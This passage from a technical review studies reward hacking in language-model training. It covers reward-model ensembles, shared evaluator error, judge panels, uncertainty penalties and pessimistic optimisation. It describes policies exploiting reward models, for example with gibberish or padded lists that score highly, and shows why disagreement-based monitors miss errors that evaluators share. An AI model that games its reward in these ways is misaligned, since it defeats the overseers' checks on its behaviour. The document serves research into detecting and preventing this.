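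(1/k) Σ wᵢ·f = w̄·f,

where w̄ is the average of the weights. This is the score of a single head, so once training is complete, an ensemble of linear heads that uses the mean is equivalent to an ordinary reward model. The minimum and the variance penalty still make use of the differences between heads.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the method with a policy and reward models of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, averaging over three seeds. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three heads largely prevented the fall and reached a gold score similar to that of three complete reward models. The heads also needed only one pass through the training data, compared with three for the complete models.

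The comparison is less demanding than it seems, because the complete models were all versions of the same pretrained model, OPT-1.3B. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that such an ensemble already lacks diversity. Ahmed and colleagues also mention an earlier summarisation experiment by Gleave and Irving, in which disagreement between heads on a shared backbone was only weakly related to the model's actual errors. Ahmed and colleagues suspect their own results differ because of the tasks.

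A compromise is to give each member its own LoRA weights, a small set added throughout the network and trained while the original weights stay fixed. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging parts of a reward model, cites an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

Another approach is to average the models' weights instead of their scores. In WARM, developers train several reward models from the same starting model, using different settings, and average each weight across them. This produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. According to *UMM-RM*, this method makes scores more reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

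| Method | What the members share | Cost of scoring a response | Disagreement can be measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain ensemble | Training data and model design | One full model per member | Yes |
| Fine-tune ensemble | Also the pretrained model | One full model per member | Yes |
| Shared backbone | Nearly the whole network | Little more than one model | Yes, between heads |
| Weight averaging | Pretrained model | One model | No |

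Weight averaging gives up the main advantage of an ensemble for oversight, which is that disagreement between the models can lower the reward or alert a person. The merged model gives only one score for each response, so developers would have to keep the original models and run them separately to detect disagreement. Merging also does not remove errors that the models share. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), training against a weight-averaged reward model still amplified a bias that the reward model had learned to reward.

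### Use by developers

Ensembles are now a standard baseline in research. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), for example, compares its method with five-member ensembles under all three rules and with a weight average of six models. There is much less public evidence that developers use ensembles to train the models they release.

The clearest statement comes from Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a reinforcement learning stage based partly on an improved version of WARM, in which the models learned from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback. This is a production use of several reward models, but they produce one merged score instead of separate scores that developers could compare. The same stage also used rewards based on running code and on known answers to mathematics problems. Other developers may use ensembles without saying so publicly.

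## What disagreement between evaluators can and cannot reveal

An evaluator here is either a reward model or a language model that acts as a judge. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, disagreement between reward models rose as the policy optimised their mean score, as a warning sign should. But an error that all the evaluators share causes no disagreement, so disagreement is less useful as a warning when they share more of their error.

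### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse J evaluators that score responses on a common scale. In the simplest version, evaluator j gives response y to a particular prompt the score

rⱼ(y) = q(y) + bⱼ + c(y) + uⱼ(y).

Here q is the true quality of the response, and bⱼ is a constant that raises or lowers evaluator j's scores on this prompt. The common-mode error c is the same for every evaluator, while the error uⱼ is specific to evaluator j. The two errors are independent, and each averages zero over the responses the policy might give.

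Let σ² be the variance of one evaluator's total error, c + uⱼ, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two evaluators. Any two evaluators have only c in common, so ρ is the fraction of σ² that comes from c. The variance of the mean error combines J variances with J(J − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

Var(mean error) = (1/J²)[Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With independent errors it would be σ²/J. The effective number of evaluators is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

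J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Eight evaluators with an error correlation of ρ = 0.65 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number of evaluators, J_eff, can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 here.

Disagreement is the variance of the scores, the quantity that the variance penalty subtracts. The shared error c is in every score and also in the mean, so it cancels. If the evaluators are equally generous, the expected disagreement is

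σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The disagreement between evaluators and the variance of their mean error add up to σ². For a fixed σ², less disagreement therefore means a larger variance of the mean error. Developers can't calculate that variance from the disagreement alone, because they would also need to know σ².

Suppose five evaluators have individual errors with variance 1 and no shared error. Their expected disagreement is 0.8, and their mean error has variance 0.2. Another five have individual errors with variance 0.25 and a shared error with variance 4. Their expected disagreement is only 0.2, but their mean error has variance 4.05. An alarm set to go off at a disagreement of 0.5 would tend to flag the first group and pass the second, even though the second group's mean error has about 20 times the variance.

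False alarms can also come from the constants bⱼ. If one evaluator scores every response to a prompt unusually high by the same amount, disagreement about all of those responses increases, but the same response still has the highest mean score.

### How many evaluators a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effective number of independent judges among nine language models from seven developers. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

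The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli also simulated judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the real panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Excluding one method with unstable results, more elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels.

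Choosing judges from different companies did not remove the correlation between them. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct label is only the one most people chose. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the same nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges on RewardBench, where each pair of responses has a designated better answer.

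Newer models are more accurate, but they share more of the errors they still make. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 response pairs from RewardBench. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

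Frontier models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six frontier ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.88 to 3.83. Yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The effective number rises as judges become less redundant, which can happen because the added judges make more mistakes the others don't share.

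The number also depends on what counts as an error. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models language-inference tasks. When answers were scored as right or wrong, the panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes, depending on the task. When the goal was to match the share of people who chose each label, it was worth 2.3 to 3.75 people. Even a correctly measured average correlation can mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that when a subgroup of judges fails together, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

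### How well disagreement tracks mistakes

Disagreement gave some information about errors in Kohli's main experiment. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. On the 681 items with any disagreement, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Flagging every item with any disagreement would have caught about 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but it would also have flagged more than two thirds of all items, and the majority was right on most of those.

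A person with limited time could still use disagreement to decide what to check first. The results may not carry over to training, though, because Kohli used fixed items that nobody had optimised to win the judges' approval. Optimisation favours responses with high scores, including those that all the judges overrate.

Disagreement has also been a disappointing way to choose which examples people should label. Gleave and Irving (*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, 2022) trained an ensemble to predict which of two summaries people prefer. They gave each member its own copy of the same pretrained model with a new, random output layer, then fine-tuned the whole copy on a separate random selection of the data. For each new label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and asked people to judge the one the members disagreed about most.

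After 4,096 labels, a model with 417 million parameters trained on selected comparisons was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons, a result that held across five training seeds. Two other selection methods also did no better than random choice. One picked the comparisons the model was least confident about. Gleave and Irving think this was ineffective because people often disagree about those comparisons too, so each label is mostly noise.

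To find out whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with predictions from a reward model trained on the full dataset. With this known target, they could check whether the ensemble disagreed most where its error was largest. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, and a correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because all of them came from one pretrained model. They tested only summarisation, where labels on randomly chosen examples may already teach a model most of what it can learn.

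Eisenstein and colleagues later confirmed that sharing a pretrained model limits diversity, but even their separately pretrained models all rewarded the same hacks. The test with a known target also didn't cover errors in the human labels, because the reward model that supplied the target was trained on those labels. Disagreement was therefore a weak indicator even of the kinds of error an ensemble is most likely to reveal.

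In a related pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained a policy directly on preferences between its own responses, choosing either the prompts with the most disagreement or prompts at random. Across three training seeds, choosing by disagreement improved the score from a separate judge by 0.023 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Three seeds are too few to tell whether choosing by disagreement helps.

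### Why the scores cannot expose a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that evaluators' scores alone can never identify the errors the evaluators share, so replacing disagreement with a better statistic computed from those scores would not solve the problem.

Take any function h(y) that averages zero over the policy's responses. Suppose the true quality is q + h instead of q, and every evaluator's error is lower by h. Each score is then

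(q + h) + bⱼ + (c − h) + uⱼ = q + bⱼ + c + uⱼ,

exactly as before. The new errors still average zero, and the disagreement is the same for every response. Since the two cases produce identical scores, any calculation based only on the scores gives the same result in both. But the mean error differs by h, and h can be as large as one likes.

Five evaluators might all give a plain answer 1 point and a flattering answer 3. The flattering answer may really be 2 points better, or the plain answer may be worth 3 and the flattering one 1, with every evaluator overrating the flattering answer by 2 points and underrating the plain one by 2. Asking a hundred more evaluators with the same taste would not show which explanation is right.

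The proof allows quality to be any function of the response. A researcher who assumes more can sometimes estimate an error the evaluators share, for instance by modelling a bias that affects them all in a known way. The estimate is only as good as that assumption, which can't be confirmed from the scores.

### When more reward models lead to the true reward

The convergence theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* seems to support the opposite conclusion. When a policy is trained on the average of n reward models, the gap between its true reward and what training on the true reward would achieve shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A hundred models therefore leave about a tenth of the gap that one leaves.

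The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from some distribution and that all rewards are bounded. It also assumes that the models are right on average:

E[rᵢ(y)] = r*(y) for every response y,

where r* is the true reward. This last assumption separates the theorem from the results on shared error. It amounts to setting c(y) to zero for every response, and then all the remaining error is of the kind that averaging removes.

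Separate training runs can be independent draws and still share an error c, so independence is not the main difficulty. When they do share one, averaging more runs brings the policy closer to the one that is best for r* + c, the true reward plus the shared error.

Training can make a small shared error matter a great deal. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

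π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the base policy and r is the reward it trains on. With β = 0.1, an unearned half point multiplies a response's odds against an accurately scored one by e⁵, or about 148. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging 25 models reduces it to 0.1, and an error of that size multiplies the odds by only 2.7. A shared error of half a point still multiplies them by 148.

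*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* acknowledges the assumption and leaves systematic bias to future work. Its main experiments compare training algorithms and do not test ensembles. The two results are compatible, but developers can't tell from an ensemble's scores whether the theorem's key assumption holds for that ensemble.

### What an outside check must supply

An outside check must provide evidence of the quality of the responses, and its errors must differ from the evaluators'. An answer key for a mathematics problem meets both requirements. This fits Rentschler and Roberts' finding that supplying correct answers to a tenth of the problems stabilised training when adding three extra evaluators had not.

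Many audits use a stronger reward model as the outside check and treat its score as the true quality, q. Suppose the score is actually q + η, where η is random noise with variance τ². Subtracting it from the ensemble's mean score leaves the mean error minus η, so the estimated variance of the mean error is too high by τ². The same noise enters every evaluator's estimated error, so it looks exactly like a shared error.

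Afrin and Shihab show that a second outside check can remove this effect. With two checks whose errors are η₁ and η₂, and with ē for the ensemble's mean error,

E[(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂)] = Var(ē),

because the other terms average zero if η₁, η₂ and ē are independent. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single check with τ² = 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two checks gave 0.623.

Outside checks are hard to make independent when they are themselves reward models. If a check overrates flattery as much as the ensemble does, subtracting its score from the ensemble's hides the error completely. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models built on different language models, Llama and Mistral. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, which had no answer key, the models tended slightly to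 rank responses in opposite orders, so at least one of them must have been a poor guide to quality there.

People can also serve as an outside check, but more of the same quick judgements may not be enough. If the evaluators learned a preference for long answers from hurried raters, another group of hurried raters would probably endorse it. The people checking need more time or better information than those who labelled the training data had, or a different method.

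### How search exploits the error that remains

The variance of the mean error describes a typical response, but best-of-K sampling picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, which is more likely than most to be overrated. Afrin and Shihab derive a bound on the average amount by which the mean score overstates the chosen response's quality.

Let z₁, …, z_K be the mean errors of the K candidates. The bound assumes that large errors are rare, in the precise sense that E[exp(λz)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. A bell curve with variance v satisfies this. The overstatement of the chosen response can't be greater than the largest of the K errors, and for any λ > 0,

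E[max z] ≤ (1/λ) log E[exp(λ max z)] ≤ (1/λ) log Σ E[exp(λzₖ)] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because exp(λ max z) is one of the terms in the sum. The last expression is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives

E[max z] ≤ √(2v log K).

Any average offset the evaluators have on the prompt also adds to the overstatement but doesn't affect which candidate wins. The expected loss of quality compared with picking the best candidate is at most twice the bound.

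For bell-shaped errors, v is the variance of the mean error. With σ = 1, the bound takes these values:

| Evaluators | v | K = 32 | K = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2.63 | 3.33 |
| Four, correlation 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.08 | 2.63 |
| Unlimited, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.86 | 2.35 |
| Four, independent | 0.25 | 1.32 | 1.67 |

With 32 candidates, four evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 lower the bound from 2.63 to 2.08. With 256 candidates, the bound is back at 2.63, so sampling eight times as many candidates cancels the benefit. Four independent evaluators would give more protection than any number of evaluators with a correlation of 0.5.

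These are upper limits, and actual losses can be much smaller. Afrin and Shihab simulated bell-shaped errors for 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates. The average overstatement was at most 56% of its limit, and the loss of quality was at most 12% of its limit.

The assumption about large errors is more worrying, because a reward hack may be exactly the kind of error it excludes. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a phrase that adds an undeserved 10 points to every evaluator's score, and all other responses get the right score. The variance of the error is only about 0.1. Using this variance for v with a thousand candidates gives a bound of about 1.2 on the average largest error. But there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate contains the phrase, so the largest error actually averages about 6.3. Reinforcement learning can also keep moving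 the policy towards responses on which the evaluators are badly calibrated, which Afrin and Shihab note the bound doesn't cover.

### A small audit with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles on GSM8K, whose problems have answer keys. They used five reward models, three built on DeBERTa and one each on Gemma and Mistral. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 problems. The researchers used 120 problems to fit the methods, 80 to estimate a guarantee and the remaining 120 to test them.

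Averaging the scores of all five reward models reduced score inflation for the selected solutions by 0.107 compared with the average for single models (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139), on a scale that removes differences between prompts. The share of correct selections rose slightly, by 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8).

No way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain mean on selected quality. Each of the six methods had to choose from the same 32 solutions per problem:

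| Method | Correct selections out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single model, chosen on other problems | 9 |
| CARE, which models shared biases | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on error covariances | 13 |

A perfect selector would have found a correct solution to 44 of the problems. The three methods at the bottom of the table beat the mean by one problem, and the interval for that difference runs from −1.7 to +4.2 percentage points. The audit is too small to rule out a useful advantage for one of the cautious methods. Also, only about 3% of the generator's solutions were correct, and nobody trained a policy against the ensemble.

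Afrin and Shihab then tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for these reward models. This version assumes only that scores and errors stay within fixed limits, and it estimates the variance of the ensemble's error using two outside checks, the answer key and a separate reward model. With 80 pairs of solutions, the median variance estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, method and number of candidates, the guaranteed limit on error was no lower than the largest error the scale allowed. A useful guarantee would have required about 100,000 pairs.

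Finding out whether evaluators share a frequent mistake takes far fewer checks. If 9.1% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, as in Kohli's data, a random sample of 50 has a 99% chance of including at least one wrong verdict. For a mistake that affects one verdict in a thousand, the chance is only 5%. Training can make a rare mistake frequent, so developers would have to keep drawing new samples from the policy's latest responses, including those on which every evaluator agrees.

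## Penalising unfamiliar outputs without an ensemble

Running an ensemble of separate reward models takes several times as much compute as running one, and the members may still share errors. A method that needs less compute is to keep one reward model, measure how far each output is from its training data, and lower the scores of unfamiliar outputs. This deduction plays the same role as the variance penalty in an ensemble. It only prevents reward hacking if the outputs that exploit the reward model are also unfamiliar to it, which is not always true.

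### Uncertainty in the last layer

A reward model's score can usually be written as r = φ·e, where the embedding e is the list of features that its pretrained network computes from the prompt and response, and φ is its last layer's weights. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue that the embedding generalises well because pretraining used a vast amount of text, while the weights depend entirely on the preference data. They therefore estimate uncertainty from the last layer alone.

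In the textbook Bayesian version, the weights have a bell-shaped prior, and each training example is a noisy reading of the score, with noise variance s². The posterior variance of a new output's score is then

Var(r) = s² eᵀM⁻¹e, with M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over the training outputs, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the prior. Zhang and colleagues multiply √(eᵀM⁻¹e) by a constant and treat the result as the width of a confidence interval, not as a posterior. Their proof assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves an extra constant in the bound. Developers can compute M⁻¹ once, before training the policy, so the estimate adds little computation to scoring an output.

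Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, λ and s are both 1, and all 99 training outputs have the embedding (1, 0). Then M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Another output at (1, 0) has a standard deviation of 0.1, and one at (0, 1) has a standard deviation of 1. Adding three training examples at (0, 1) would reduce the latter to 0.5.

The formula contains no labels, so it measures how much data the model had about outputs of this kind, not whether the data were right. It can also overstate coverage when the data are preferences. If both responses in every training pair are polite, the comparisons provide no evidence about how much politeness is worth, but M still treats politeness as well covered. Computing M from the differences between paired embeddings would avoid this.

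In an experiment with known true rewards, Zhang and colleagues found that their estimate tracked the gap between the true reward and the proxy.

### Lack of data and human disagreement

A reward model can also produce its own estimate of uncertainty. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, replaced the usual single score with a mean μ and a spread s for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. One of their two training methods maximises the likelihood of the human ratings R, which means minimising

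log s + (R − μ)² / 2s².

For a group of similar responses, the best s² is the average squared distance of the ratings from μ. The spread therefore measures how much ratings vary, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Lou and colleagues use disagreement among three such models to separately estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data.

Their other training method draws a random score from the distribution and minimises its squared distance from the rating. It produced the more accurate reward model, scoring 92.9% on RewardBench compared with 91.7% for maximum likelihood and 92.0% for a version with no spread. But averaged over the random draws, the loss is (μ − R)² + s², which is lowest at s = 0 whatever the ratings are, so it does not train the model to predict a wide spread where people disagree. Lou and colleagues report that low-uncertainty predictions were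 more reliable, but a spread learned this way may reflect how far training had progressed on similar inputs.

More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but doesn't make people agree. Suppose half of all readers rate a dry, ironic answer 9 and the other half rate it 3, while everybody rates a bland answer 5. The ironic answer has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting half the standard deviation gives it 4.5, which is below the bland answer's 5, and more ratings wouldn't change that. Over a training run, such a penalty would push the policy away from humour, unusual styles and any opinion that divides readers.

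Lou and colleagues propose discarding or penalising outputs with high uncertainty of either kind, because they consider the reward unreliable in both cases. When the uncertainty comes from disagreement between raters, doing so is a judgement about whose preferences should count. That judgement may be sensible if the low ratings come from people who noticed a danger that others missed, but the spread of ratings alone isn't enough to tell that case from a difference in taste.

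### Training a network to recognise familiar outputs

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts a technique from research on exploration, in which a small network learns to predict the output of a fixed one. The small network's prediction error is high in situations unlike those it trained on. Exploration methods give agents a bonus for visiting such situations, but Yu and colleagues gave them a penalty instead.

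Their fixed target T(x, y) is the internal state of the reward model after its tenth layer, for prompt x and response y. To train the predictor P, they had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the language model whose answers they wanted to select, write responses to up to 5,000 training problems from GSM8K. The predictor learned to reproduce the reward model's internal state for these responses. It needed no human labels or correct answers. The adjusted score is

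r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

and best-of-n then picks the response for which this is highest. The error costs about as much to compute as the reward. In the experiments, Yu and colleagues first put rewards and errors on a common scale, and λ worked as a mixing weight, with 0 meaning the reward alone and 1 the penalty alone. Weights between 0.6 and 0.8 did best on GSM8K.

Predictors with the same architecture as the reward model had about half the reconstruction error of simpler ones, but selection with them was less accurate at n = 512 (78.4–80.2% compared with 81.3–82.2%). Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor that is too capable also reproduces the features of unfamiliar responses, which makes them harder to detect. Developers therefore can't choose a predictor by its training loss and need some problems with known answers to check it. The target also matters, since the best final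 accuracy was only 74.9% when the target was a random network, as in the original exploration method.

### Results as n grows

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 responses per problem and scored them with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They applied the predictor trained on GSM8K, unchanged, to MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and to BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from other fields. Each cell below gives accuracy at the best n, followed by accuracy at n = 512.

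| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K the penalty prevented most of the decline. The paper describes accuracy as improving steadily with n, although its figures include a 1.5-point drop.

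The results on the other two benchmarks are harder to interpret. The penalty helped on problems unlike those the predictor had trained on, but it worked best when the reward was not used at all. On BigBench-Hard, adding the reward model to the selection halved the final accuracy. A developer would do better to stop using such a reward model than to correct its scores. The penalty alone picks the most typical of 512 responses, and on these tasks typical responses were right more often than highly rewarded ones.

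Formatting explains at least some of the gain. The prompt asked for the final answer after a special marker, and many of the highly rewarded wrong responses omitted the marker. In one example, a response to a problem about laundry used the wrong person's total, arrived at 50 pounds instead of 100, and left out the marker. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000, but the adjusted score ranked it 996th. Yu and colleagues think the predictor probably reacted to the missing marker. They also say that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer, so filtering out badly formatted ones helps by itself. Comparing the predictor with a rule that rejects responses without the marker would show how much the predictor adds, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

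The paper's theory makes the central premise an assumption. It represents each response as a list of features and supposes that the reward model is exactly right about the familiar ones. If u is the unfamiliar part of a response, and w is the weight vector the reward model wrongly applies to it, then

r = r* + w·u ≤ r* + ‖w‖‖u‖,

where r* is the true reward. Subtracting λ‖u‖ with λ = ‖w‖ gives a score that is never above the true reward. Yu and colleagues prove that, in simple networks, the size of the prediction error is roughly proportional to ‖u‖, and that cautious selection then comes close to the best possible choice as n grows, while ordinary best-of-n does not. If the reward model also had an error in a familiar feature, u would not contain it and no value of λ would remove it.

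### What a rare response can hide

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead apply pessimism to the whole distribution of responses. Let Δ be the reward model's error and ε² its average square over the base policy's responses. For any other policy π, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[Δ] = E_π₀[(π/π₀)Δ] ≤ ε√C, with C = E_π[π/π₀].

C measures how much π relies on responses that the base policy π₀ rarely gives. Best-of-n makes a response at most n times as likely as it is under π₀, so C is at most n, and the possible overstatement grows with √n. If π always gives a response that π₀ gives 1% of the time, C is 100. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward model could be wrong about that response by 0.5, because an error of that size on 1% of responses accounts for all of ε even if the model is right about the rest.

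Huang and colleagues prove that this difficulty affects every method that uses only the base policy and the reward model. For each such method and any C of at least 16 that the base policy allows, there is a case where the method does worse than a policy with coverage C or better by at least ε√C/4, which is 0.125 in this example. More computation doesn't help, because it adds no information about the true reward.

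Their algorithm limits C directly. Maximising E_π[r] − (β/2)C gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − τ)/β),

where the constant τ makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's probability grows in proportion to its score above τ, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The algorithm approximates this policy by drawing responses from the base policy and accepting some of them at random. Extra samples only improve the approximation, so performance doesn't fall as n grows. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off where best-of-n declined.

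Yu and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote this paper, object that the method rarely beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. The method treats two responses the same if they are equally rare and have the same score, even if the reward model is reliable on only one of them.

Methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs usually rely on keeping it close to the initial policy. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that this can fail even when the data cover the good responses well, because a single example of a poor response can mislead training. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if a response wins its only comparison by luck, its best-fitting score is infinite because it has never lost. The result also covers χPO, which uses the same kind of regularisation as Huang and colleagues' algorithm.

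Keeping the policy close to the base policy can also be too strict, because distance from the base policy is only a rough substitute for uncertainty about the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic and then trains the policy with no KL penalty. Without the penalty, training on the ordinary proxy led to reward hacking, but training on the pessimistic one produced good policies far from the base policy, which a KL penalty would have excluded.

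### Discounting rewards in gridworlds and simulated robots

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by a measure of uncertainty instead of subtracting a penalty:

J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)).

Here μ is the average of five estimates of the action's long-run value, σ_m is their standard deviation, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the rewards that three simulated annotators assign. The method does use an ensemble, though of value estimates rather than reward models, and it penalises disagreement among the annotators. The division works as intended only when μ is positive. When μ is negative, greater uncertainty raises the score. For example, an action worth −10 with a denominator of 5 scores −2.

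In the main test, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Three trap cells offer 4 points but are bad under the true reward. Over the last 100 training episodes, a standard agent entered traps 4,289.5 times on average and the discounting agent 274 times, a reported reduction of 93.6%. In another comparison in the paper, with the same grid size and number of episodes, the counts were much lower, at 141 and 10, but the percentage reduction was similar.

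The simulation partly builds in the warning, because one of the annotators gives rewards with a standard deviation of 1.0 on traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so σ_h marks the traps for the agent. Discounting still helped without this signal. From a baseline of 16.2 trap visits, the value estimates alone reduced visits to 4, the annotators alone to 9, and both together to about 0. But Singha found that σ_m tends to fall as the agent gains experience, while σ_h stays high in the traps. If an agent keeps using the same exploit, it becomes familiar with it, and then only the annotators' programmed disagreement discourages the exploit.

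The agent may also have avoided the traps without completing the task. Its true return settled at about −4.0, which is what an agent that never reached the goal would get after 40 steps at −0.1 each. However, its observed return of 9.1 suggests that it did reach the goal, and the paper does not reconcile the two figures.

Singha also tested the method on two simulated walking robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. On one, standard agents reached returns of about 350, while the discounting agent stayed near 110. Singha takes 110 as the level of normal walking, based on a separate policy trained with a penalty for jerky movement, and treats much higher returns as a sign of exploitation. By this measure, an agent that had learned less would also appear not to exploit the reward. Singha says policies above the threshold were inspected by hand, which helps, but return alone isn't enough to tell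 better walking from exploitation.

Small environments like these can show that a penalty works when exploits are uncertain, and what its downsides are. But the experimenter decides where to put the traps and the noise, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a language model's exploits are uncertain.

### Ordinary-looking hacks and strange good answers

The premise can fail in two ways. Suppose a reward model scores four responses and the penalty equals the prediction error.

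| Response | True reward | Proxy reward | Prediction error | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gibberish that triggers a high score | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Padded answer in list form | 1 | 3 | 0 | **3** |
| Original, better solution | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The penalty eliminates the gibberish, which would otherwise have scored highest, but it also eliminates the best answer, so the padded list scores highest. A larger penalty wouldn't change this, because the list looks entirely familiar.

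The padded list resembles the answers that Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant learned to overuse. A single list was not unusual in their preference data. Training changed the proportion of lists, which a penalty on individual outputs can't detect. Developers could detect it by comparing a large sample of the policy's outputs with the training data, if they measured the right feature. OpenAI's goblins were similar, since one mention of a goblin is harmless and only the frequency was strange.

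Pessimistic methods in general risk losing original solutions. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) explains that a pessimistic method overestimates fewer options but underestimates more. This works well when a bad choice has serious consequences and the familiar options are adequate. It works poorly when people use best-of-n to find a proof or a design that the model would rarely produce, because the answers they want are unfamiliar by definition.

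A developer could use the prediction error to decide when to involve a person, instead of turning it into a penalty. Singha suggests that an agent could hand over a decision when its uncertainty is high compared with the value it expects. For the four responses, this would send the gibberish and the original solution to a person, who could easily tell them apart. The padded list would not reach that person unless somebody also checked a random sample of familiar outputs.

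## Training against the worst reward that fits the proxy

Penalties on unfamiliar outputs rely on a guess about where a reward model goes wrong. A more explicit approach is to define the set of rewards that might be the true one and train a policy to do well even under the one that gives it the lowest score. This gives a guarantee only if the true reward is in the set. However, if the set is too large, the safest policy does little more than copy the base policy.

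### A bound from correlation

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this by calling a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two may differ by any amount. Reward hacking then means that a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic simulation, training on average speed taught the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway flowing freely but left the cars on the ramps stuck.

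The definition leads to a bound on how much true reward a new policy gains. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the base policy's visits, and call them P (proxy) and T (true). Let μ₀ and μ be the shares of visits that the base policy and the new policy make to each state–action pair. These are occupancy measures, scaled to add up to one. The proxy gain is G = Σ (μ − μ₀)P, and the true gain is D = Σ (μ − μ₀)T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

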